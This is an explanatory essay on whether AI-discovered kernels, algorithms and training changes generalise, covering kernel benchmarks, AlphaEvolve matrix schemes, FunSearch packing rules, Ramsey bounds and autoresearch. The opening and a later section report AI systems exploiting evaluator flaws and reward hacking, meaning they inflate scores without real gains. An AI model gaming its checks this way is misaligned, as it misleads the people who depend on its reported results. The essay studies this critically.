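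This is a clear case of evaluator exploitation. A 100-fold speedup over a mature library should have looked suspicious, because no kernel can exceed the chip's bandwidth and arithmetic limits. It would have been easy to check the measured times against those limits.

### KernelBench and its stricter successors

Most work on machine-written kernels uses *KernelBench* (2025), a set of 250 tasks in three levels: single operations, short sequences of operations and whole networks. The benchmark runs the new kernel and the PyTorch original on the same inputs, compares the outputs and measures both times. Its main score is

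fast_p = share of tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch

fast₀ is the share of kernels that are correct, and fast₁ is the share that are both correct and faster than PyTorch. Early models did poorly on fast₁. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) cites a score of 17% on the easiest level for KernelCoder, a model trained specifically to write kernels.

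KernelBench tests each kernel on a single input configuration, so it doesn't show whether a kernel works for other input shapes. The evaluation group METR also found problems in about 40 of its tasks, and Sakana's researchers later flagged many more. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that an improved search got an average speedup of 3.13 times on the 200 tasks in the first two levels. Without the flawed tasks, nearly 90 in all, the average fell to 1.49 times.

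Two examples show what had inflated the average. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero except along its diagonal. The PyTorch version performs the full multiplication, including the zeros, while the new kernel only scales each row and is 51 times as fast. The speedup is real, but a programmer could get most of it by rewriting the PyTorch code. Another task includes a softmax step, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one. The lists in this task have only one entry, so the step always gives 1. The new kernel fills in the 1 before the remaining steps and is 124 times as fast as PyTorch, but it would be wrong for any longer list. These two kernels alone would add almost 0.9 to a simple average of the speedups over 200 tasks.

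Lange and colleagues built a replacement called robust-kbench, which tests kernels with several input sizes and starting weights. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests kernels on both ordinary random inputs and inputs in which about one value in a thousand is 50 times larger than normal.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Inputs used to test correctness | Baseline for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
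| KernelBench | 250 | One configuration per task | PyTorch |
| robust-kbench | 12 kernels, including some for gradients | Several sizes, starting weights and random seeds | PyTorch, ordinary and compiled |
| KernelBenchX | 176 | Ordinary values and rare extreme ones | PyTorch, measured again on each of six GPUs |

Whether a kernel counts as correct also depends on the permitted numerical error. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes another kernel-writing system, tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ to match production needs, and Lange and colleagues used 10⁻⁵. A loose tolerance can miss bugs like one that Wang and colleagues found in a kernel meant to compute the average of eˣ over a long list. The kernel processed the list in blocks and filled up the last block with zeros, but e⁰ is 1, so each of these zeros added 1 to the sum.

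Suppose the list has a million random numbers and the blocks hold 1,024 each. The last block then contains 448 extra zeros, which make the result about 0.03% too high. This error would pass a test with a tolerance of 10⁻² but fail one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. If the length of the list were an exact multiple of 1,024, there would be no extra zeros, and the mistake would go undetected at any tolerance. A kernel can therefore pass a test on one convenient shape and still give wrong answers on most others.

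Stricter tests also lowered the estimate of how many kernels are useful. Wang and colleagues compared five ways of generating kernels, and the best produced correct ones for only 31% of tasks. Of the correct kernels, 46.6% were slower than ordinary PyTorch, and the median speedup was only 1.0008 times. None of the methods solved any of the six tasks on quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. The best current systems would probably do better, because some of the methods asked a model for a single attempt and the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2.

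### Other shapes, operations and chips

Lange and colleagues ran their search on one input shape per task and then timed the winning kernels on other shapes. The kernels for layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer, and for a small linear layer followed by ReLU lost speed, while a kernel for a ResNet block kept its advantage. Lange and colleagues call the losses overfitting, which seems fair, since the search did not reward kernels for performing well on more than one shape. AlphaEvolve's tile rule was scored on many shapes and averaged a 23% gain over expert work, so it is a better example to follow for anyone who needs a general kernel.

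The same team also took kernels found on an H100 and ran them on two other NVIDIA GPUs. The table shows their speed relative to ordinary PyTorch on the same chip, so 1 means no gain. A backward pass computes the gradients used in training.

| Kernel | H100 | RTX 4090 | A6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS normalisation | 3.93 | 3.46 | 2.88 |
| Convolution, ReLU and pooling | 3.40 | 4.39 | 4.28 |
| Linear layer with ReLU | 2.65 | 2.75 | 1.77 |
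| ResNet block | 2.49 | 1.34 | 1.40 |
| Linear layer, backward pass | 1.19 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| Max pooling, backward pass | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Eight of the eleven kernels other than layer normalisation beat PyTorch on the H100. Of those eight, six also beat it on the RTX 4090 and seven on the A6000. Most large gains partly survived, but small ones could become losses. The ResNet block kept its advantage on other shapes but lost most of it on other chips, so a test of one kind of transfer is weak evidence about the other.

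I left out layer normalisation because its baseline is unclear. The comparison across chips lists that kernel as 12.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch on the H100, but only 0.18 times as fast as compiled PyTorch, which merges operations before running them. Elsewhere, Lange and colleagues say their reported speedup for this kernel is relative to compiled PyTorch, so the two numbers may be swapped. Either way, the kernel is much faster than one baseline and much slower than the other.

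Compiled PyTorch is sometimes slower than ordinary PyTorch. A kernel for cross-entropy, a common measure of prediction error, was 25 times as fast as the compiled version but slightly slower than the ordinary one. A fair test would compare each kernel with whichever version is faster, and on the H100 eight of the twelve kernels were still faster than both.

KernelBenchX covers six GPUs and finds larger differences. The share of correct kernels slower than PyTorch ranged from 18% on the A100 to 76% on the L20. Wang and colleagues also divided each kernel's best speedup across the GPUs by its worst. The median ratio was 2.15 and the largest was 21.4. A kernel with the median ratio might run at 1.5 times PyTorch's speed on one chip and 0.7 times on another. Some of this variation comes from PyTorch, whose own kernels suit some chips better than others. *CUDABench* (2026) tries to avoid this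 problem by scoring each kernel against the chip's performance limits instead of against PyTorch.

There is less evidence on whether skill at writing kernels carries over to new operations. Lange and colleagues tested Kevin-32B, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write CUDA kernels, on their twelve tasks. They report results for nine, and the best of its 40 attempts at each task beat ordinary PyTorch on three of them. On a linear layer with ReLU, its best kernel ran at a third of PyTorch's speed. The team's own search did better on most tasks, but it used several larger models and feedback from the chip.

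Language models also adapt kernels to input shapes less than one might expect. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), researchers told models which input shape a kernel was for and tried ten sizes. Three tile sizes accounted for up to 78% of the matrix-multiplication kernels. The kernels were usually still correct, but an ordinary parameter search found settings that made them faster. A model seems to write the kernel it has seen most often, and a simple tuner can then fit it to the shape. If this is typical, much of the adaptation to a new setting doesn't need a language model.

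### Kernels in production at Meta

Meta needs kernels for many settings because it runs more than 1,500 ad-ranking models on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on its own MTIA chips. According to *KernelEvolve*, an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and optimise a kernel for one platform, and a new hardware generation makes old optimisations obsolete every 12 to 18 months.

*KernelEvolve* describes a system that searches for a separate kernel for each combination of operation and chip. A knowledge base supplies facts about each chip, including the MTIA, which is proprietary and so absent from the language models' training data. The system produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks, and for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three platforms. In production, it cut development time from weeks to hours, and its kernels ran up to 17 times as fast as PyTorch.

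These figures again come from the developer, and "up to 17 times" is the best case. The speedup also depends on the baseline. PyTorch's versions of common operations such as matrix multiplication are already highly optimised, but unusual operations in advertising models may have had little attention. The 480 correct results show that the search works on three platforms, but not that any single kernel works on all three. Meta says it built the system because kernels do not carry over from one platform to another.

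Meta's main concern is often whether a chip has a kernel for an operation at all. Its models use more than 200 operations to prepare data. If its MTIA chip lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta has to prepare the data on separate servers. In one model, the slowest 1% of requests then took at least 97 milliseconds, compared with 61 when the preparation happened before the request reached Meta's accelerator servers. For such an operation, a correct kernel of middling speed may be worth more than a 20% improvement to a matrix multiplication. It then matters more that the kernel stays correct in other settings than that it stays fast.

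### Running the search again

People who build these systems can argue that kernels don't need to transfer, because they can repeat the search for every new chip and shape. The reported costs support this argument. Lange and colleagues spent about $5 on language models for each kernel and an hour and a half on four GPUs. *Kevin* cites a cost of $15 per kernel for an earlier system. *Xe-Forge* (2026), a system for Intel GPUs, typically needs 10 to 20 language model calls per kernel, and at most about 50.

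At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, one search by Lange and colleagues' method costs about $23. If the kernel takes 5% of a job's time and becomes 1.2 times as fast, the job costs 0.8% less, so the search pays for itself once the job costs about $2,800. Training a single large model costs companies far more than that. Covering 200 operations on three platforms with the same method would cost around $14,000, while Meta estimates that experts would need at least 23 years of combined work to do it. The comparison is rough because production kernels may be harder than benchmark tasks, but the gap is large enough to allow for some extra difficulty.

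Running a new search for each shape is less practical when shapes change often. A server that runs a language model constantly receives texts of different lengths and can't start a 90-minute search for each one. It needs either a kernel that works well across a range of shapes or a rule that instantly picks a suitable variant, which is the purpose of AlphaEvolve's tile rule.

Moving a search to new hardware also takes preparation, some of it by experts. *Xe-Forge* could move to AMD chips, according to its designers, but someone would have to replace its collection of optimisation patterns, its hardware queries and its list of typical faults. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that, in a contest for NVIDIA's B200 chip, kernels that agents wrote with expert guidance beat those from fully autonomous agents across the operations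 evaluated. Experts can reuse much of the work of preparing a platform for many kernels, so the effort falls mainly on the first few.

Outside customers have begun to run the search on their own code. Novikov and colleagues say that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and that the drug-discovery software company Schrödinger sped up its molecular models about fourfold. Novikov and colleagues don't report how much of these gains came from kernels or how well tuned the original code was. Still, the examples suggest that the search method is easier to apply in new settings than the kernels it finds.

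I think the reply is weakest on correctness. Every new search is another chance to exploit a flaw in the evaluator, and the more often a company searches, the less likely a person is to read each winning kernel. According to *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a central failure mode of such systems is that an agent improves an easily computed score without advancing the real goal, or even while harming it. The study covers thousands of runs in two settings, one of which is GPU kernels, and scores the results on tasks hidden from the agent.

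A kernel that is slightly wrong on rare input shapes can distort a model's training without anyone noticing, whereas a slow kernel wastes some money and will be noticed the next time someone measures its speed. The estimate of $23 per search includes GPU time for tests on several sizes and seeds, but not the kind of expert checking that confirmed AlphaEvolve's attention kernel was correct for every possible input. Limiting the search to choices that can't change the result, as Google did with tile sizes, avoids most of this checking but rules out the larger gains that come from restructuring a kernel.

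## How general are the algorithms found by AlphaEvolve and its predecessors?

How far these results generalise depends mostly on the kind of result. AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices works for every pair of matrices it covers, but it has so far had little practical use because it needs extra additions. Google says a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve has saved computing power for over a year, but a packing rule from the earlier system FunSearch came last when outsiders tested it on other data. AlphaEvolve's record-breaking graphs each improve the bound for a single case, and the programs that found them don't seem to work on other cases.

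An identity, such as a recipe for multiplying any two real 4×4 matrices, holds for every input in its domain, so only its speed and rounding errors can vary between uses. A heuristic is a rule that usually gives a good answer, such as putting each parcel in the fullest box that still has room for it. It may do badly on inputs unlike those used in the search. A single construction, such as a graph with some rare property, has little bearing on other cases unless a theorem builds on it or the program that found it works elsewhere.

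### Strassen's method and recursion

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. As Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write it, the products are

p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂), p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁

p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂), p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)

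p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁), p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Adding and subtracting these products gives the four entries of the answer. The top right entry, for example, is

p₁ + p₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

which is what the usual method gives.

In every product the a's stand to the left of the b's, and the proof never swaps them. The entries can therefore be matrices themselves, for which the order of multiplication matters. To multiply two 4×4 matrices, cut each into four 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method then needs seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 in total, while the usual method needs 64. Larger matrices allow more levels of this recursion. If a scheme multiplies k×k matrices with M multiplications, repeating it on n×n matrices takes

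n^(log_k M)

multiplications. The exponent is log₂7 ≈ 2.807 for Strassen's method and 3 for the usual one. One multiplication saved in the small case therefore gives a larger percentage saving with every level of recursion.

In 2022 AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic 1 + 1 = 2, so some of the terms that cancel modulo 2 no longer do. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

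| Scheme for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Entries it works for | Exponent when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | Any | 3 |
| Strassen, two levels | 49 | Any | 2.807 |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 | 2.777 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers | 2.792 |

A 4×4 scheme can be applied recursively through six levels to multiply 4,096×4,096 matrices, because 4⁶ = 4,096. AlphaEvolve's scheme then takes 48⁶ (about 12.2 billion) multiplications, about 12% fewer than the 49⁶ (about 13.8 billion) that Strassen's method takes.

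### Wider number systems and earlier results

AlphaEvolve's original scheme was no use for matrices of real numbers, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Dumas and colleagues removed this limit with a well-known symmetry. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

(UAV⁻¹)(VBW⁻¹) = U(AB)W⁻¹

so someone can change A and B in this way, apply a scheme to the changed matrices and then undo the change in the result. The changes only mix entries by adding them with fixed weights, and the scheme can absorb them into its existing sums. The number of multiplications stays the same while the fixed weights change. Dumas and colleagues found a choice of U, V and W that turned all the complex weights in AlphaEvolve's scheme into fractions.

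The new version works in any number system that allows division by two, including the real and complex numbers. This rules out arithmetic modulo 2 and direct use with ordinary computer integers, which wrap around at a power of two. The same approach removed the complex numbers from another AlphaEvolve scheme, which multiplies a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix with 63 multiplications instead of 66. The published schemes were therefore more general than they first seemed, though it took further work by mathematicians to show this.

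AlphaEvolve's scheme was not the first of its length. In November 2024, about six months before AlphaEvolve was announced, Igor Kaporin published a similar scheme with 48 multiplications for complex numbers, which he found by numerical optimisation. AlphaEvolve's scheme is the more general of the two, however. Dumas and colleagues report that Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, found that no such change of weights can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's scheme.

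The other result is much older. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd used the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

to multiply matrices of ordinary numbers. The products a₁a₂ and b₁b₂ each depend on only one of the matrices, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. For 4×4 matrices this takes 32 multiplications for the mixed products and 16 for the reusable ones, which is also 48. But the identity holds only if a₂b₂ = b₂a₂, which is true of numbers and not of matrices. Winograd's method therefore can't be repeated on blocks. AlphaEvolve's advance was to reach 48 without this restriction, so the claim that it beat a record from 1969 is correct only for schemes that allow recursion.

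### Additions, memory and rounding errors

Reducing multiplications usually requires more additions. The first rational version needs 315 additions and shifts (divisions or multiplications by small powers of two) for each 4×4 step, while two levels of Strassen's method need 198 additions. Programs that use such methods normally apply them for only a level or two before switching to ordinary multiplication, so each "entry" is a large block. One step of the new scheme therefore saves one of 49 block multiplications (2%) but adds 117 more additions and shifts of whole blocks.

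Memory bandwidth limits the speed of these extra operations, as it does for activation functions. NVIDIA's A100 can perform about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but moves only about 2 trillion bytes per second. With blocks of 4,096 × 4,096, the saved multiplication would have taken about 0.4 milliseconds, while the extra additions and shifts would take about 5 milliseconds if each one went through main memory. Merging several of them into one pass would help, and Dumas and colleagues think about 230 operations per step may be achievable. Even then, the extra additions would take more than a millisecond by this estimate. Dumas and colleagues list better use of memory and caches as future work.

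Rounding errors are another concern, especially for neural networks, which often use number formats with few digits. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, compared upper bounds on the largest error. Each 4×4 step multiplies this bound by 288 in their first rational scheme and by 12² = 144 in two levels of Strassen's method, so after six steps their bound is 2⁶ = 64 times Strassen's. By choosing U, V and W differently, they reduced the factor from 288 to 148, close to Strassen's. In their tests, the new version also had smaller errors than other fast methods.

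There is no sign yet that any version of the scheme saves time in practice.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev had more immediate practical use. In 2023, Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind used this reinforcement learning system to reduce the number of processor instructions in routines that sort a handful of numbers. Such a routine can be as reliable as a mathematical identity, because a program can check it on every possible order of the inputs. Three numbers, for example, have only 13 possible orders, counting ties.

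The LLVM project, which maintains widely used programming tools, added AlphaDev's routines to its standard C++ library, so many programs could use them without anyone having to adapt them. The routines work correctly in lists of any length, but the speed gain is much smaller for long lists. DeepMind reported up to 70% for very short lists but only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items, because sorting a long list involves much other work. Within two months, Cassio Neri published a routine for sorting three numbers that he reported was both shorter and faster than AlphaDev's, so the search had improved on the library's old code without finding the best possible code.

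### FunSearch's packing rules

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next item is known. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The standard hand-designed heuristic, Best-Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch used a language model to evolve a function that scores every open bin for the current item, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score.

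One of the resulting rules, which *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) calls FS1, scores a bin by the gap that the item would leave. A gap of 2 or less gets the top score of 4, and slightly larger gaps score less. A gap of 8 scores 0.9, but a very large gap scores 0.99. Unlike Best-Fit, the rule therefore sensibly avoids gaps too small for most later items, by either filling a bin almost completely or leaving plenty of room.

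The evolved rules clearly beat Best-Fit on the kind of data used in the search. The table shows by what percentage each rule exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins. The FunSearch column gives results for FS1 on the uniform sizes and for FSW, a separately evolved rule, on sizes from a Weibull distribution. This distribution is a skewed curve that often fits real data.

| Test data | Best-Fit | FunSearch |
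|---|---|---|
| Uniform sizes, shortest lists | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Uniform sizes, longest lists | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Weibull sizes, 1,000 items | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Weibull sizes, 10,000 items | 4.0 | 0.4 |

The advantage of these rules grew with the number of items, so they passed one common test of scale. They did much worse when Sim and colleagues changed the data, testing five hand-designed heuristics and five evolved with language models on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best-Fit came first overall and on all but two of the datasets, and FS1 came second overall. FSW came last on every dataset and used 113% more bins than the minimum on average, compared with 5.85% more for Best-Fit.

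The code of the two rules suggests why one failed so much more badly. If b is the room left in a bin, B the room in the emptiest bin and x the size of the item, FSW starts from

(b − B)²/x + b²/x² + b²/x³

Changing the unit of measurement doesn't change the problem, but doubling every number doubles the first term and halves the last. FSW can therefore make different choices when only the unit changes, which Best-Fit never does. FS1 also contains fixed sizes, but it gives the same score to all gaps above its last threshold. On a dataset with very large bins, it presumably takes the first bin with room, which is a respectable heuristic. Units probably don't fully explain FSW's poor results, since it also came last on a dataset with sizes from another Weibull distribution.

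Sim and colleagues retuned the constants in the evolved rules, which changed the results on the 12 datasets by at most 2.5% in either direction. They suggest that no amount of tuning could fix rules this specialised. Their experiment doesn't quite support that, because they tuned the rules on the original kind of data, and tuning on the new datasets might have helped more.

In another test, they generated new problems for different rules to win, all with item sizes between 20 and 100. Excluding the problems each rule was meant to win, FS1 came within 1% of the best result on 20% of them and a third FunSearch rule, FS2, on 28%, compared with 12% for Best-Fit. FS2 had ranked in the lower half on the 12 datasets. FS1 and FS2 had evolved on data much like these new problems, so they seem to generalise to new orders of arrival but not to new distributions of item sizes.

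Someone who packs a stable stream of similar items could reasonably prefer a specialised rule. Sim and colleagues cite a cost of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch run, which a large warehouse might recover quickly. The risk is that the stream changes and nobody notices. It might be safer to keep the rule's idea of avoiding awkward gaps and drop its particular numbers, but *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) found that nobody had yet turned the insight behind the evolved rules into a reusable principle.

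### Scheduling, storage and caching at Google

Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines, which is like bin packing with several capacities. If a machine runs out of memory, its spare processor capacity is wasted. AlphaEvolve produced a short rule for assigning jobs, which Novikov and colleagues report recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. They also value the rule because engineers can read it, predict what it will do and correct it.

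Only Google can check the 0.7% figure. If it is right, it is good evidence that the rule generalises over time, since the mix of jobs must have changed during more than a year of use. It is weak evidence that the rule would work at other companies, whose jobs may need memory and processor time in different proportions. The rule is worthwhile even if it works only at Google, because 0.7% of Google's computing is a great deal.

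In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported several more results of this kind, again without outside checks:

- Spanner, Google's large distributed database, regularly merges its stored files. A refined rule for doing so reduced write amplification, the amount of data written to storage for each unit that users asked to write, by 20%.
- AlphaEvolve helped find better cache replacement policies, which decide what to remove from a small, fast memory when it is full. The search took two days, and similar work by people had taken months.
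- It also suggested new strategies for compilers, which cut the storage space that software takes up by nearly 9%.

The best cache policy depends on which data programs tend to request again, so a policy found for one service may be poor for another. The same is probably true of the Spanner rule. The compiler strategies could apply more widely, because a compiler can use the same strategy on every program it processes. Novikov and colleagues don't report how much better the cache policies are, or which software the 9% covers.

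### Graphs for Ramsey numbers

The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every graph with n points contains either r points that are all connected to one another or s points with no connections among them. One graph with 60 points that contains neither 3 such connected points nor 13 such unconnected points is enough to show that R(3, 13) is at least 61. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to raise nine such lower bounds. The bound for R(3, 13) rose from 60 to 61, and the largest improvement was from 213 to 219, for R(4, 19).

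They evolved programs that search for graphs. Each program returns a valid graph and a larger one that may contain some violations. The valid graph scores one point per vertex, and this score is doubled if the graph matches the record size or quadrupled if it beats the record. The larger graph earns a bonus of up to half a point if it has few violations compared with a random graph. This bonus helps the search identify programs that are close to finding a larger valid graph.

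The search programs did not generalise. Nagda and colleagues say that each program seems specific to its own pair r and s, and that success did not seem to transfer to other pairs even when they let the programs run for a reasonably long time. But all nine record-breaking searches began from families of graphs that mathematicians already knew. Seven used circulant graphs, where the points sit on a circle and each is connected to the points at certain fixed distances. The knowledge that worked across many cases was therefore mostly human, and the language model had to select and combine it for each case.

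The scoring method transferred much better than the programs. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) adapted it to another problem using OpenEvolve, a free imitation of AlphaEvolve. They wanted to place as many ones as possible in a table of a given size without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine intersections. They determined the exact maximum for three table sizes and gave lower bounds for 41 more, at a cost of $15 to $30 per size.

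Many of these bounds are probably not the best possible. Bhan and colleagues tried seven sizes whose maximum was already known and reached it in only four. They know of no earlier explicit lower bounds for the 41 open sizes to compare theirs with. The seven programs they describe in detail vary in how much they could generalise. Two do little more than print a finished table. Three repeatedly remove some 1s and add others, and Bhan and colleagues think this approach might work for other sizes, but they did not test it.

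### From one case to every case

A theorem can sometimes extend a single construction to larger cases. FunSearch's best-known mathematical result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three lie on a line. It found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another always gives a cap set in the combined dimensions, so the record also gives a set of 512² = 262,144 points in 16 dimensions, and larger ones in 24 and beyond, although better constructions may exist there. FunSearch only improved a lower bound, although Chen and Jiang write that it solved the cap set problem, and it is still unknown how fast the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added.

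Matrix multiplication works in the same way, since recursion turns a scheme for one small size into a method for all large ones. Complexity theory offers another route to general results. In an earlier paper, Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for gadgets, small structures that translate one kind of problem into another. A better gadget strengthens a theorem about how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the best answer. Georgiev and colleagues cite the resulting limits for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip) and for MAX-k-CUT (splitting a network into k parts). These limits apply to all fast algorithms, but Nagda and colleagues say designing suitable proofs took considerable human effort.

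AlphaEvolve can also search for a general rule, as it did in generalizer mode with the Kakeya construction. Georgiev and colleagues report that it only sometimes turned results for a limited number of sizes into a formula for every size. It was much more reliable at finding single objects. Novikov and colleagues say that, on a set of more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

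One likely reason for the difference is that many problems have no simple formula, so the best object for 11 points may look nothing like the best one for 12. A general formula also needs a proof, whereas a program can check a single object directly.

### Search rules for unfamiliar games

The best evidence that LLM-driven search can produce a transferable heuristic comes from games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) builds on AlphaEvolve but splits each game-playing program into two parts. The first part, the mechanism, is the same for every game. It selects which line of play to examine next, combines the results and chooses a move. The second part, the knowledge, is specific to one game. It estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, and in card games it also guesses the hidden cards.

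Li and colleagues separated the parts because evolving them together tends to fit the mechanism to the quirks of individual games. A weak mechanism can also look strong if it happens to have good knowledge. They therefore compared each new mechanism with PUCT, the search rule used in AlphaZero, while giving both the same knowledge. The score for one game is

(result with new mechanism − result with PUCT) / (best possible result − result with PUCT)

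which measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the mechanism gains. They combined these scores across 50 games in a way that ignores the extremes, so a mechanism could not win by doing brilliantly at a few.

They repeated the whole search five times and tested the evolved mechanisms on games the search had not used. Each program had 50 milliseconds per move. The table gives the share of games in which the evolved mechanisms ranked above PUCT, averaged over the five runs.

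| Games | Number of games | Ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the search | 50 | 65% |
| Held out, designed by people | 19 | 62% |
| Generated by a language-model system | 360 | 70% |
| Positions judged by neural networks | 17 | 53% |

The advantage hardly changed on unfamiliar games, unlike FSW's advantage on unfamiliar packing problems. But PUCT was not always the strongest rival. The evolved mechanisms ranked above an older method, Score-Bounded search, in only 52% of the held-out games, which is close to a tie. They also showed no clear gain over PUCT when trained neural networks supplied the knowledge, as they do in the strongest modern systems. With only 17 games, that test had a standard error of 8 percentage points and could have missed a modest improvement.

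Part of the success may come from how the evolved mechanisms adjust to each game. The mechanism from one run scales its exploration by the range of possible payoffs, and the mechanism from another explores more when there are many legal moves. FSW had no such adjustment, and its choices changed with the unit of measurement. The five runs produced quite different formulas that performed about equally well, which suggests that many mechanisms would work and that training on varied games mattered more than any particular formula.

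The game-specific part transferred less well. Li and colleagues tested the programs on three small games with hidden information, measuring how much each would lose to an opponent who knew its strategy and responded perfectly. The evolved mechanism alone did better than PUCT, matching it with a tenth to a twentieth of the simulations. But adding the evolved method for guessing hidden information raised this loss from 0.91 to 1.21 in simplified poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in a dice game. That method relied on how opponents had behaved during the search, so a different kind of opponent could exploit it.

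A general mechanism also can't make up for missing knowledge. For the held-out games, a language model first had to write new evaluation rules from each game's instructions, and all the competing mechanisms used the same rules. The evolved players lost nearly every game against dedicated programs set to medium or full strength. Even against the weakest settings, they scored at most 7% in chess, at most 10% in Go on a small board, and 32 to 41% in Othello.

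## Do improvements found by AI research agents survive at larger scale?

Some do, but nearly all the evidence comes from models at most a few times larger than those used in the search. Changes that an agent found while training a 12-layer language model also sped up a 24-layer one, and methods that agents designed to reduce misbehaviour still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Anthropic tried another agent-designed method on a production model, it found no measurable gain. Most of the improvements came from better settings and known techniques rather than new ideas.

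### Editing a whole training script

The searches that found Swish and Lion each changed only one component of the training run. An AI research agent, a language model that writes and runs code over many steps, can often edit the whole training script, including the architecture, optimizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule. It keeps a change if the score improves, and adds each new change to the ones it has kept.

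Changes made this way can depend on one another. For example, the best learning rate depends on the batch size, and both depend on the optimizer. Twenty accepted changes form 190 pairs that could interact. The agent measured each change only on top of those it had already accepted, so its results don't show whether an early change still helps at the end or would help on its own.

Agents also keep some useless changes by luck. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes, 600 of which make no real difference, and keeps any that beat the current score by at least two standard deviations of the noise. It will keep about 14 of the useless changes.

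Many of these searches, including the one that found Primer, train each candidate for a fixed amount of time. The result therefore depends on the hardware, because the number of steps that fit into that time affects the best balance between how fast each step runs and how much it improves the model.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Andrej Karpathy used a tool he called autoresearch to let an agent work on nanochat, his publicly available code for training small language models. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent ran for about two days on a 12-layer model, tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20 that lowered the error on held-out text. When Karpathy applied those changes to a 24-layer model, its "time to GPT-2" fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

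nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines time to GPT-2 as how long eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that beats OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, on a combined score from 22 tests. The search had used prediction error, so the changes carried over to a different measure as well as a larger model. Karpathy had also tuned the original code carefully by hand, which makes it a better baseline than most.

This may be partly because the agent had found mistakes. The Bitcoin Street Journal (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention layers and missing regularisation on the value embeddings, extra vectors that the model stores for each token. Fixing such mistakes is likely to help at most model sizes, whereas a learning rate tuned for 12 layers may be wrong for 24.

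The 11% is the combined effect of all the changes, an average of about 0.6% each, so some may do nothing in the larger model. Earlier changes had saved more time, starting from a baseline run of 3.04 hours in January 2026, according to nanochat's documentation. The documentation also requires improvements to work across model depths, which guards against the most obvious kind of overfitting, but only within one family of small models.

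In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun. He reported that it produced a lot of tuning but also new architectural features, some of which helped, and that the time fell to 1.65 hours. The agent had to write new code for these features, but the ideas came from a project where people had already tested them.

Outsiders have repeated Karpathy's search, but there does not seem to be an independent trial of his 20 changes in other training code. The New Guard ran autoresearch on a laptop GPU with a third of the memory that Karpathy's set-up is designed for. In 127 experiments, every sophisticated technique made the results worse, and only making the model faster helped. This is to be expected with a fixed time budget on a slow chip, because the model gets through so few steps that extra ones help more than almost anything else. The result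 doesn't contradict Karpathy's, but it suggests that someone with other hardware should run the search again instead of copying his changes.

### Controlled studies of training code

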